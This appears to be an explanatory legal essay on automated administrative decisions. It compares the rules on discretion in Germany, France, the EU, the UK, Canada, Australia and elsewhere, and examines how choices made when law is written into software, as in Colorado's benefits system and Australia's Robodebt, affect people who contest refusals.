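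A statute might let a town waive the fee for a market stall, while the town's internal guidelines require staff always to waive it for schools. The town still has discretion under the statute, but it has already decided how to use it, and a program could follow the guidelines. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat this as a borderline case of permissible automation. Some scholars also accept automation if the facts leave only one lawful outcome.

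A breach of § 35a usually makes the decision unlawful but not void. Scholars treat the breach as an error of form, so a court may disregard it under § 46 if it made no difference to the result. A household that owed the money anyway may therefore gain nothing by showing that no statute allowed the program to decide. However, the authority cannot repair the breach afterwards under § 45 and has to start a new procedure. The Bavarian ruling of 2021 on the broadcasting fee is hard to reconcile with this view, because the court thought that a staff member's later review had cured any defect. If the program decided a matter that required discretion, the error is one of substance and the decision may be void.

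Parliament has more freedom than the authorities. More specific statutes take precedence over the Administrative Procedure Act, so Parliament could pass one that lets a program exercise discretion in a particular field.

South Korea's Article 20, enacted in 2021, expressly covers artificial intelligence systems but excludes discretionary decisions. Spain's national provision, Article 41 of Law 40/2015, does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions, but some regions have set their own limits. Aragon, for example, prohibits automated decisions that require subjective criteria. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) report that most Spanish scholars reject the full automation of discretionary decisions.

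Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, changed its position within a year. Both of its main rulings concerned software that assigned teachers to schools across the country. In April 2019 it approved automation for standardised procedures that rest on verifiable data and involve no discretion. In September the regional court in Rome still held that an algorithm could never provide the guarantees of a fair procedure. In December the Council of State saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, summarise its conditions as transparency, non-discrimination and "non-exclusivity", which means that an official must be able to check the result and either confirm or reject it.

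Australia has no general legal framework for automated decisions yet, although a royal commission recommended legislation in 2023, when it found the Robodebt scheme unlawful. Barlow reports in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* that a government bill on the disability insurance scheme, before parliament in June 2026, proposed to let computer programs exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements. The bill would even have covered decisions for which the law requires a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a person needs a wheelchair ramp.

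On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to restrict automated decisions. It would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements and require that a person can override high-risk systems, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Bills from independent members seldom pass without the government's support. The government has its own plans, which the Attorney-General is to lead, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

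Aged care assessors could not change the computer's classification until the government made one concession and allowed corrections. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) attributes this to a revolt in the Senate that forced the government to act. Assessors can correct a result only if it is "clearly incorrect", so an assessor who merely thinks a frail man needs more help than the program allows may still have to accept the result.

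### Programs that rewrite their own rules

French law limits what the software may do and requires that the authority be able to explain it. In 2018 parliament passed a data protection law that let authorities take individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, arguing among other things that the administration would give up its power to make rules. In decision 2018-765 DC the Council upheld the law because the algorithm could apply only rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance.

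The ruling lists several conditions. The notice must state that an algorithm produced the decision, and the authority must disclose its main characteristics on request. If it cannot do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. If the person asks the authority to reconsider, it may not use an algorithm alone to answer.

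The best-known condition, which concerns learning systems, is that the authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how it worked in their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm may not be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

A model that a ministry trains once and then freezes does not revise its own rules, so this last sentence does not exclude it. The duty to explain is the bigger obstacle. If a frozen model refuses a student's grant because thousands of numerical weights add up to a low score, the ministry can describe the training but may not be able to say in detail why it refused this student. If the ministry rents a language model, the supplier may also replace it with a new version overnight. The ministry then loses control of the changes,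 even though the model did not revise its own rules.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in case C-817/19 in 2022. An EU directive requires airlines to pass on passenger data, which police units then compare with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. It was also concerned that a passenger who cannot find out why a program picked her out can hardly defend herself in court.

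The software in that case took no decisions itself, and staff had to review every match. The review was justified, since at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been matched wrongly. The Court was stricter than the French Council in that it excluded self-learning systems even where a human looks at each case. But it was interpreting one word in one directive, so the judgment is not a general ban on learned models in public administration. It is persuasive for other fields where the law demands fixed criteria.

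Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows authorities to use AI only to support their work, and a person remains solely responsible for the decision. Galetta and D'Ancona read this as putting the Council of State's principle of non-exclusivity into statute. The law uses the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce an output but not software that only executes rules written by people. A learned model therefore may not take even a trivial decision alone. A simple program that calculates a fine seems to fall outside Article 14, though the Council of State's 2019 conditions still apply to it.

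### How much harm a wrong decision could do

In Canada's federal government, whether a computer may decide alone depends on how serious the effects could be. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, requires departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put a system into use. The result places the system on one of four levels, from Level I, where the effects are small, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and permanent. The system may make the final decision alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make it at Levels III and IV.

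The level depends on a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Level II ends at 50% and Level III at 75%. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards may deduct 15% from its raw impact score. With that deduction, a system with a raw score of 56% drops from Level III to Level II, and the department no longer needs a human to take the final decision. That may be sensible if the safeguards prevent harm, but the department answers the questionnaire about its own system, so it has a reason to rate it favourably.

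Canada's method also classifies systems rather than individual cases. A program that renews fishing permits may be rated Level I because most applicants fish for fun, even if one of them lives off the catch and would lose his income without a permit. A rule like the German tax code's can distinguish his case, because it depends on whether the individual case gives a reason to involve an official.

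The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sorts systems by risk. Only the uses on a list count as high-risk, so Ferrari Zumbini's statement that the Act classifies the AI systems of public administrations as high-risk is too broad. The list includes systems that authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it. The authority must assign competent staff to this oversight, keep records, monitor the system and, before first using it, assess its effects on fundamental rights.

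None of this requires a person to approve each refusal. The Act requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for certain kinds of biometric identification. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### What data protection law adds

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A decision is exempt if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

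Authorities normally need the last exception, authorisation by law, because a tax bill is not a contract and consent means little if the alternative is to go without a benefit. A State that wants fully automated decisions therefore generally has to legislate for them. The legislature can write its own exception and has some freedom in choosing the safeguards. The Regulation lists a right to human intervention, to state one's case and to contest the decision, but by its wording this list applies only to the exceptions for contracts and consent.

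Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as medical records. An authority can base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 protects only individuals, so if a program refuses a bakery company a licence, the company has to rely on administrative law.

The European Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that also amends the AI Act and other digital rules (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The new version would have replaced the right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Companies had more to gain from this than authorities, because the exception for decisions authorised by law would have stayed much the same.

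The change may never happen. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

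The United Kingdom, which kept the Regulation as national law after leaving the EU, has already changed course. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the shift as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles divide the work as follows:

- Article 22A defines the decisions concerned: they have significant effects and no meaningful human involvement.
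- Article 22B keeps a restriction for decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data.
- Article 22C requires safeguards. The person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers add detail, for example on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the reform takes away people's existing right to a human decision except where sensitive data is involved. That is a fair description of the general rule, although the old right already had exceptions. Unlike a prohibition, safeguards that apply after the decision may not help a tenant who doesn't understand the letter or gives up, because she will never ask for the human intervention the law offers her.

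The reform also leaves a gap. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. According to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), the data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance at the end of March, and regulations made this year require it to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

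### One refusal in four countries

Suppose Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Canada all deny housing benefit to households whose rent exceeds a local ceiling, unless a refusal would cause particular hardship. A cook's rent is 140 a month above the ceiling. She writes in her application that she cannot move because her son has dialysis three times a week at a nearby hospital. A program rejects the application within a minute, without anyone reading it.

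In Germany the refusal is unlawful. Housing benefit falls under the Social Code, so § 31a applies, and a letter about dialysis is a reason for an official to take over. The same section obliges the authority to consider important facts that the automatic procedure would miss. But the refusal is probably not void, so the cook has to challenge it in time. If a statute had allowed automation, § 35a might have helped her less. German courts usually treat hardship as a vague legal term that they can review in full, so deciding on it involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

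French law does not allow the program to decide this case alone, because the letter contains health data. Even if the program ignored the letter and so processed no such data, it left out the hardship exception, and the Constitutional Council allowed algorithms to apply only the law in force. If the cook had written about her debts instead, a program with fixed criteria could have lawfully refused her, provided that the criteria properly accounted for the exception, the notice disclosed the algorithm and the office could explain the result.

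Under British data protection law, the answer also depends on what she wrote. Because she mentioned dialysis, Article 22B applies, and the office would need her explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. If she had written only about debts, the program could refuse her as long as the office provided the safeguards. Separately, the common law allows an authority with discretion to follow a policy, but the authority must remain willing to consider an exceptional case. If the program couldn't take hardship into account, a court could set the refusal aside even if data protection law allowed it. The office would also need the legal power to let a computer decide. The Social Security Act clause that grants this power covers the minister's decisions, but not a local council's.

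Canada's directive does not bind the provinces, so this example assumes that a federal department runs the benefit. Losing a home near the hospital is hard to reverse, which suggests Level III and a human decision. The department might instead choose Level II, arguing that applicants can apply again next month. The program could then refuse her without a human decision. If Level II was the wrong choice, the refusal would not automatically be invalid, because the directive is an internal instruction and not a statute. She would have to argue that the decision was unreasonable or the procedure unfair.

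### Why should discretion matter?

One explanation for the limit on discretion is that computers can't handle discretionary decisions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a reading of § 35a that the legislature wanted to confine automation to cases that IT systems could manage easily and courts could fully review. This made sense in 2017, when authorities used programs with fixed rules, which were poorly suited to open questions.

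Arias and colleagues met this difficulty when they translated the rules on school places in Madrid into a logic program. Pupils get points for having a sibling at the school or living in its district, which is easy to program. But the rules also allow exceptions for *force majeure*, which they do not define in advance, and let each school award some points for circumstances it chooses. The program checks the fixed criteria and then lists the lawful options for the rest, with reasons for each, and the school chooses among them.

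Current language models weaken this explanation. A model can read the cook's letter, compare it with a thousand earlier applications and write a reasoned assessment of her hardship. It may judge some cases badly, but so do officials. A rule based only on the limitations of computers would lose its justification as they improved.

However, the German limit never fit that explanation well. No program in 2017 could have judged whether a project serves a "prevailing public interest", yet § 35a does not exclude automating that decision, because courts can review it in full. Some scholars would like § 35a to exclude it. Any computer could draw lots between two equally suitable stallholders, but if a statute lets the town choose freely between them, the town has discretion and § 35a forbids automating the choice.

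The legal limit on fully automated decisions follows what courts can review more closely than how difficult the decision is. Where the law allows only one right answer, a judge can find it and correct the program. Where the law allows several, a judge can check whether the authority followed the procedure, got the facts right and stayed within the law, but, as Arias and colleagues explain, cannot say that it should have chosen a different lawful answer. Control over that choice is left to a superior who can give instructions, a minister who answers to parliament, and voters who can remove a mayor. This control requires a human decision-maker whom they can hold to account for the choice.

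This second explanation, that only certain people may exercise public power, also fits the other countries better. South Korea lets AI take decisions but still excludes those that involve discretion. The French Council and the EU Court asked whether people had set the criteria, and proof that a self-revising system was more accurate would not have satisfied them.

A good objection is that an authority can exercise its discretion in advance, by writing the guideline that the program follows. The competent authority has then made the choice, much as Bull argued in 1964. But legislatures often grant discretion so that someone can respond to a case nobody foresaw. A rule-based program that follows the guideline will miss the boy's dialysis unless someone thought of hospitals when writing it. A language model can take the dialysis into account, but nobody with authority has chosen how much weight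 it gives that fact, and a more capable model would respond better without changing this.

A legislature could make the model's choice lawful by statute, as the Australian disability bill proposed, but that would not by itself give anyone a reason to answer for the choice. The legislature could deal with this by letting courts review such choices in full. Judges hold back from discretionary decisions out of respect for the judgement of the authority that the law appointed. If no one at the authority exercised any judgement in the cook's case, and no guideline settled it beforehand, the court has little to defer to.

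## Who makes the choices that the program carries out?

People, not the program that rejected the cook's application for housing benefit, set the rent ceiling and decided to leave out the hardship exception, perhaps years before she applied. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) therefore treats an automated decision as one part of a longer process. That process starts when somebody commissions the system and runs through design, data, training and testing to the effects of the decisions and any later investigation. Many of the choices made during it look technical, and few go through the procedures that lawyers associate with making rules.

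### From a sentence in a statute to a program

Suppose a statute grants help with nursery fees to any parent who lives alone with a child and earns less than 2,000 euros a month. A programmer has to settle in advance the difficulties that an official could settle as they came up.

The first difficulty is that the sentence can be read in two ways. A waitress earns 1,700 euros in most months and 2,300 in December, an average of 1,750 over the year. She loses the December payment if the program tests each month separately, but keeps it if the program tests the average. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of ambiguity leaves the choice to the person writing the code.

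The terms also need definitions. Someone must decide, for example, whether the waitress lives alone if she has a lodger. Even a term that the law defines can cause trouble. EU law generally limits a lorry driver's daily driving time to nine hours, and a device in the cab called a tachograph records it. Suppose a driver queuing at a port moves forward for ten seconds of every minute for thirty minutes. Adding up the seconds gives five minutes of driving. Counting every minute in which the lorry moved gives thirty, and classifying each minute by what the lorry did for most of it gives none. EU technical rules prescribe how the device must classify each minute, so the legislator made this choice and published it. Tachograph calculations have still led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany.

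The next choice is which data to use. The nursery program could use the wages that employers report each month or last year's tax assessment. With the assessment, a father who lost a well-paid job in January would appear too rich for help all year. Data often only approximate the facts that matter under the law. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, describes a case that involved no computer. An authority refused protection to a person fleeing an armed conflict based on a single figure, the number of casualties in the region divided by its population. The EU Court of Justice objected that the authority should have examined all the circumstances.

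Someone must also set thresholds and defaults. One such threshold is the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that red-light cameras often allow, according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). A default determines what happens when information is missing. In Indiana, an automated welfare system introduced after 2006 treated any departure from the application process, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate, and the applicant lost the benefit.

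With a learned model, the choice of examples replaces some of these decisions. If officials used to refuse most parents with lodgers, a model trained on their files will probably do the same, whether or not those refusals were right. With a language model, somebody writes the instructions, and "if in doubt, ask for more evidence" would lead to very different results for the same families than "if in doubt, refuse".

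Testing depends on which cases people try. A thousand test families with steady wages would not reveal the problem with the waitress's December income. If the person who misread the statute also writes the expected answers, the program will pass the tests despite the error. Finally, a correct program can become wrong when the law changes. If parliament raises the limit to 2,100 euros from 1 January and the authority doesn't update the program until March, the program will unlawfully refuse families just above the old limit for two months.

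| Choice | Who usually makes it | Does a legal procedure govern it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the statute, defining terms | Policy staff and lawyers; the programmer, if their instructions leave a gap | Seldom for the code itself, unless legislation defines the term closely |
| Selecting data | The authority, within the limits of what other bodies hold | Data protection law restricts use, but does not ensure that the data suit the rule |
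| Thresholds and defaults | A ministry, the authority or a supplier | Sometimes: under the German tax code, the states' highest tax authorities settle the details of the risk filter with the federal finance ministry |
| Training data, prompts | Developers, often at a company | The EU's AI Act sets standards for the data behind high-risk systems; prompts rarely have a procedure of their own |
| Testing | The project team and the supplier | Yes in Finland and in Canada's federal government; in many other places only the contract |
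| Updating | Maintenance staff or the supplier | The new law binds the authority, but usually no separate procedure covers the change to the code |

### One speed limit, fifty-two programs

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether a speed limit leaves any of these choices open, since applying one seems to require only comparing two numbers. They fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed over an hour-long commute, and gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. One group had instructions to follow the letter of the law, a second had instructions to follow its intent, and a third worked from a legally reviewed written specification.

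*Strict-ish liability*, a Practical Ethics blog post on the experiment, reports that this one drive produced anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The reviewed specification narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

An example shows how the results could vary so much. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the car stays just above the limit for three minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 180 tickets, one that treats the three minutes as a single offence issues one, and one that allows a small tolerance issues none. The law does not specify which method to use because nobody needed such a rule when a police officer with a radar gun measured each car once. The drive also included hills, where the car went over the limit even with the cruise control set correctly.

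The programmers had no legal training, and no police chief looked at their results. A real authority would soon notice a program that fined one commuter hundreds of times, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much systems in actual use differ. A program that was twice as strict as it should be would be harder to spot.

Practical Ethics concludes that an algorithm cannot include the discretion of an officer with a speed gun, but any programmer can add part of that discretion, such as a tolerance of five kilometres an hour. The program will miss a driver's emergency, however, like the dialysis of the cook's son, unless somebody thought of it beforehand. Hartzog and colleagues go further and argue that legislators wrote many such laws assuming lenient and incomplete enforcement. If so, a program that catches every violation changes the law in practice, even though the wording stays the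 same.

Some designers depart from a clear rule on purpose. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes an example in the automated system that calls balls and strikes. The written rule defines the strike zone by the batter's body and stance, but the system uses fixed percentages of the batter's height instead. The automated zone is easier to measure and harder to manipulate by crouching.

### Wrong rules in Colorado

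Mistranslations of law into code have also occurred in real benefit offices. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), an influential American law article, examined the Colorado Benefits Management System, which processed applications for food, medical and other assistance. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Under one of these rules, women with breast cancer were refused medical cover because of income and asset limits that no law contained. The system also required applicants for food assistance to say whether they were "beggars". *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) notes that this word appeared in neither the law nor the administrative guidance.

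A clerk who invents an asset limit affects only their own applicants, and a colleague may notice, but in Colorado an invented limit applied to everyone in the state until somebody corrected the code. Citron objected, among other things, that American administrative procedure statutes normally require an agency to publish a draft of a new binding rule and invite comments, whereas a programmer can introduce one without telling anybody, even by accident.

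Including someone with legal training on a programming team does not always prevent legal errors. Escher and colleagues studied fifteen teams that turned an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code into software to advise ordinary people. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when a law student had taken part, and the participants did not notice the errors.

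The researchers blame a difference in training. They say computer scientists tend to look for a closed set of rules, while lawyers weigh the text against its purpose and the way courts apply it, and the pairs had no method for combining these approaches. All the participants were students working on a short task, and a ministry with experienced staff and months to do the work should do better. But many real projects also have short deadlines and staff without joint training. The harshness is the more worrying result, because a person wrongly told that the law offers no help may never apply.

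Language models can now do some of this translation. In *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), researchers connected with Georgetown University had models turn American rules on food and medical benefits into code. The models did better with detailed prompts and simple policies, and the researchers concluded that people must review the results. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but a detailed prompt contains decisions somebody has already made, such as how to treat the waitress's December wages. If the prompt omits such a decision, the model will produce code based on a reading that nobody at the authority chose.

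### What "socially constructed" means

Sociologists often describe algorithms as socially constructed, a phrase taken from research on older technologies. In the 1980s Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used it to describe the bicycle. The high-wheeled model appealed to athletic young men, but many other people thought it dangerous, and the low bicycle that replaced it was not the only possible outcome. Applied to a benefits program, the phrase means that people with particular aims chose its rules, data and limits and could have chosen others. It also means that the program's output binds a family only because an institution treats it as a decision.

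People make the choices that the program carries out, but not every result is a matter of opinion. An income of 1,200 euros every month is below 2,000 however one reads the statute. Some results are also ones that nobody foresaw or wanted. Idaho, for example, used a statistical formula to set care budgets for disabled adults. Smuha reports that a record of "other neurological impairment(s)" lowered one kind of budget by 8,095 dollars, and that needing help with eating lowered it by 5,715. No official had decided that people with greater needs should get less. The formula's amounts were derived from the data, and these reductions probably arose because several of the factors overlapped. But people chose the data and the method, and put the formula into use without removing results that any care assessor would have found absurd.

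So people can be responsible for a result because of a choice they made, even if they did not intend the result. People also still have choices after a program is built. Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, a study of Danish authorities, assumes that technology shapes and limits what people can do but does not determine it. For example, a caseworker cannot record a temporary lodger if the screen has no field for one, but the authority can add the field.

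### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong even though the statute was clear and the programmers made no mistakes. Unemployment benefit depended on a person's income in each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. The tax office had annual figures from employers. Comparing the two could suggest that someone had reported too little, but it could not show in which fortnights they had earned the money.

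Compliance staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They selected the most likely cases and could ask an employer for payslips. In its 2015 budget, the government decided to pursue far more cases and counted on savings of more than a billion dollars. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that assuming equal earnings in every fortnight would not be consistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission later found that the proposal submitted to Cabinet stated that no new legislation was necessary and did not mention this averaging.

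The online system came into general use in 2016. It prompted recipients to confirm or explain the difference between the figures, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they did not answer or could not find their payslips, the program spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported. It then recalculated the benefit and raised a debt, often with a 10% recovery fee. Staff no longer routinely checked with employers. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

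A hypothetical woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Her employer's report covers the whole tax year, so averaging assigns her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. In this simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

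| January to June | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction of the benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
| Benefit she received | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported her income truthfully and owes nothing, but the program bills her A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the recovery fee. The arithmetic in both columns is correct. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes, but the people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year are those who move in and out of work.

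In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal and continued to use averaging, though staff dealt with recipients more often in later versions of the scheme. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer rely on averaging alone. Days later it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay an alleged debt. The court declared by consent that the demand was invalid, because nobody could have been satisfied from averaged income that she owed the money.

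In 2020 the government promised refunds and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. According to the judge who approved the settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. In its July 2023 report, the Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

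The program did what people had designed it to do. Ministers wanted the savings, officials chose to apply annual figures to a fortnightly rule, and the design treated a failure to reply as confirmation of the figures. Escher and colleagues cite later assessments that trace the haphazard design to a wish to be tough on welfare and cut spending. An official could have made the same calculation by hand. Automation made it cheap enough to repeat hundreds of thousands of times, and it removed the staff who might have telephoned the employer.

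### From judging cases to fixing outcomes

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), which looked at large Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In what they called a *street-level* bureaucracy, officials met applicants or read their files and judged each case. In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, officials still handled the case but followed the questions on a computer. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, the computer decided routine cases, and the remaining staff built the system, supervised it or answered questions from the public. The power to choose had moved to the people who translated the legislation into software. Bovens and Zouridis worried that constitutional controls were still aimed at officials who decided cases.

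A doctor or manager who compares two patients on a hospital waiting list can decide at that moment how much weight to give to pain, age or time already spent waiting. If a program ranks the patients, somebody has to fix the weights for everyone in advance. Ferrari Zumbini, who gives this as one of her examples in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, calls making such choices in advance the anticipation of discretion.

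A small change in the weight given to each criterion can change which patient is treated first. Suppose patient A scores 8 out of 10 for severity and 4 for waiting time, and patient B scores 6 and 10. If severity counts for 70% and waiting time for 30%, A gets 6.8 points and B gets 7.2, so B has the operation first. At 80% and 20%, the totals are reversed and A goes first. The order changes when severity counts for 75%. A hospital board might debate whether A or B should go first, yet leave the choice between 70% and 80% to an analyst because it looks like a technical setting.

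Choosing in advance has advantages. Two similar patients get the same treatment even if one has a more persuasive family, and the board can publish the weights, debate them and correct them for everyone at once. These advantages depend on the board knowing that there is a choice to make. Ferrari Zumbini warns of discretion hidden in the code, away from public debate. Fewer people now exercise discretion, and many of those who have newly gained it do not think of themselves as decision-makers. This does not settle whether people in the State keep as much agency after the shift.

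Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when the people who design and run a system do not record their choices because it never occurs to them that anyone will need to know. If the analyst picked 70% because it was the example in a manual, there may be no document for a court or a new hospital director to read.

### When a company makes the choices

Many of these people do not work for the State. According to Ferrari Zumbini, private companies produce almost all the AI technology that the British public sector uses, and outside firms develop many of the systems in the Netherlands. Dutch authorities use standard contract clauses that leave final responsibility with the buyer. Their tenders often require the supplier to provide documentation and make human intervention possible.

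Procurement law regulates how an authority chooses a supplier, but not what "lives alone" means or who should decide that. The contract can also create the wrong incentives. Escher and colleagues report that government contractors in the United States often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids. The authority then saves money by skipping the tests that would have found the wrong rules.

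A supplier's secrecy can prevent others from checking the choices it made in designing a system. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies. The applicant did not get the information, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected as intellectual property. An authority that contracts for such a system may itself be unable to examine the rule it applies.

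Governments share the blame with the companies they hire. When Indiana outsourced and automated its welfare eligibility checks, the tender listed among its aims to "move clients off the welfare rolls", so a supplier that made the process easier for applicants would have been working against one of the state's stated goals. IBM won the contract in 2006, and the state ended it in 2009 after years of wrongful refusals.

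Ferrari Zumbini uses a bus network to show how a public body can keep the important choice. A town asks a company for an algorithm to improve its routes. Moving one stop by 900 metres might speed up the whole network but leave some residents with a long walk. If the company delivers a single plan, its engineers have already decided how to weigh travel time against cost and coverage, perhaps without realising it. The town could instead ask for several plans that weigh these factors differently and let the council choose. The engineers would still decide which plans were technically possible, but the councillors would have to vote on whether a faster network justified the longer walk for some residents.

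## How can a person contest a decision that no official took?

Someone who receives a wrong tax bill or benefit refusal from a computer program rarely knows who chose the program's rules, and usually has to challenge the result. The steps are much the same as for an official's decision. The authority tells her what it has decided, hears her side, gives reasons, reconsiders if she objects and defends itself if she sues. But these steps developed when somebody at the authority had read the file and could answer questions about it.

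Spain's electricity discount for poorer households, the *bono social*, shows what changes when no official takes the decision. Suppose a widow in Zaragoza applies for it through her electricity company and is turned down. The company entered her details in BOSCO, a government program linked to tax and social security data, which reported that she didn't meet the conditions. The company must follow BOSCO's result and pass it on, as *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a judgment of Spain's Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court), explains. If she had qualified, she would have received 35% off the energy part of her bill, or 50% if her income were especially low.

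### Finding out, and being heard

The refusal comes from an electricity company, so the widow may assume that an employee read her application and rejected it. If she calls the company, its staff can see only the result she already has.

European data protection law requires whoever collects personal data to tell people about such automated decisions. This information is often in a privacy notice, which the widow may have clicked away weeks before the refusal. In France, the decision itself must mention the algorithm, and since July 2020 a fully automated decision that does not has been void. Ferrari Zumbini reports that a 2021 Spanish decree requires authorities to publish their automated acts with a description of the data and logic behind them. A lawyer can use this information, but the widow would first have to suspect that a program was involved.

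An authority must normally hear a person before it decides against her. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act makes an exception in § 28 for decisions issued with the help of automatic devices. Under § 39, the authority may also omit the reasons for such decisions if the circumstances do not call for any. These exceptions made sense in 1976, when computers mostly calculated large numbers of similar payments and there was little to say about each one, but they suit a refusal or an accusation much less well.

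A hearing is useful only if the person's answer can change the result. A rule-based program cannot take account of information that its form has no field for, so that information has no effect unless it brings in an official. In a German tax return, an entry in the free-text field does this.

### Reasons in law and descriptions of software

If the widow asks why she was refused, she might receive either of two answers. The first is that her income last year was 13,200 euros and the limit for a person living alone is 12,600 (both figures are invented). This is a legal reason, because it gives a fact and a rule that together justify the refusal. The second is that the program fetched her income from the tax database, compared it with a threshold and returned a negative result. This describes how the software worked, and it can be accurate even if the refusal is unlawful, for example because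 the database still counted her late husband's wages. The first answer would let her spot that mistake, since she knows what she earned.

When a rule-based program refuses an applicant, the condition she failed is also the legal ground for the refusal, so the authority could easily print it in the letter. BOSCO gave a reason only when it could not carry out the check at all. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that the electricity company may not need to know why an applicant failed, but objected that applicants had no other way to find out.

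A learned model makes the connection harder, because a low score is not a legal ground. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned such a score. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy for withholding the rest. But the information it sent showed her as a very good credit risk.

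An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the company had done enough. She sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court concluded that she needed to see the data about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

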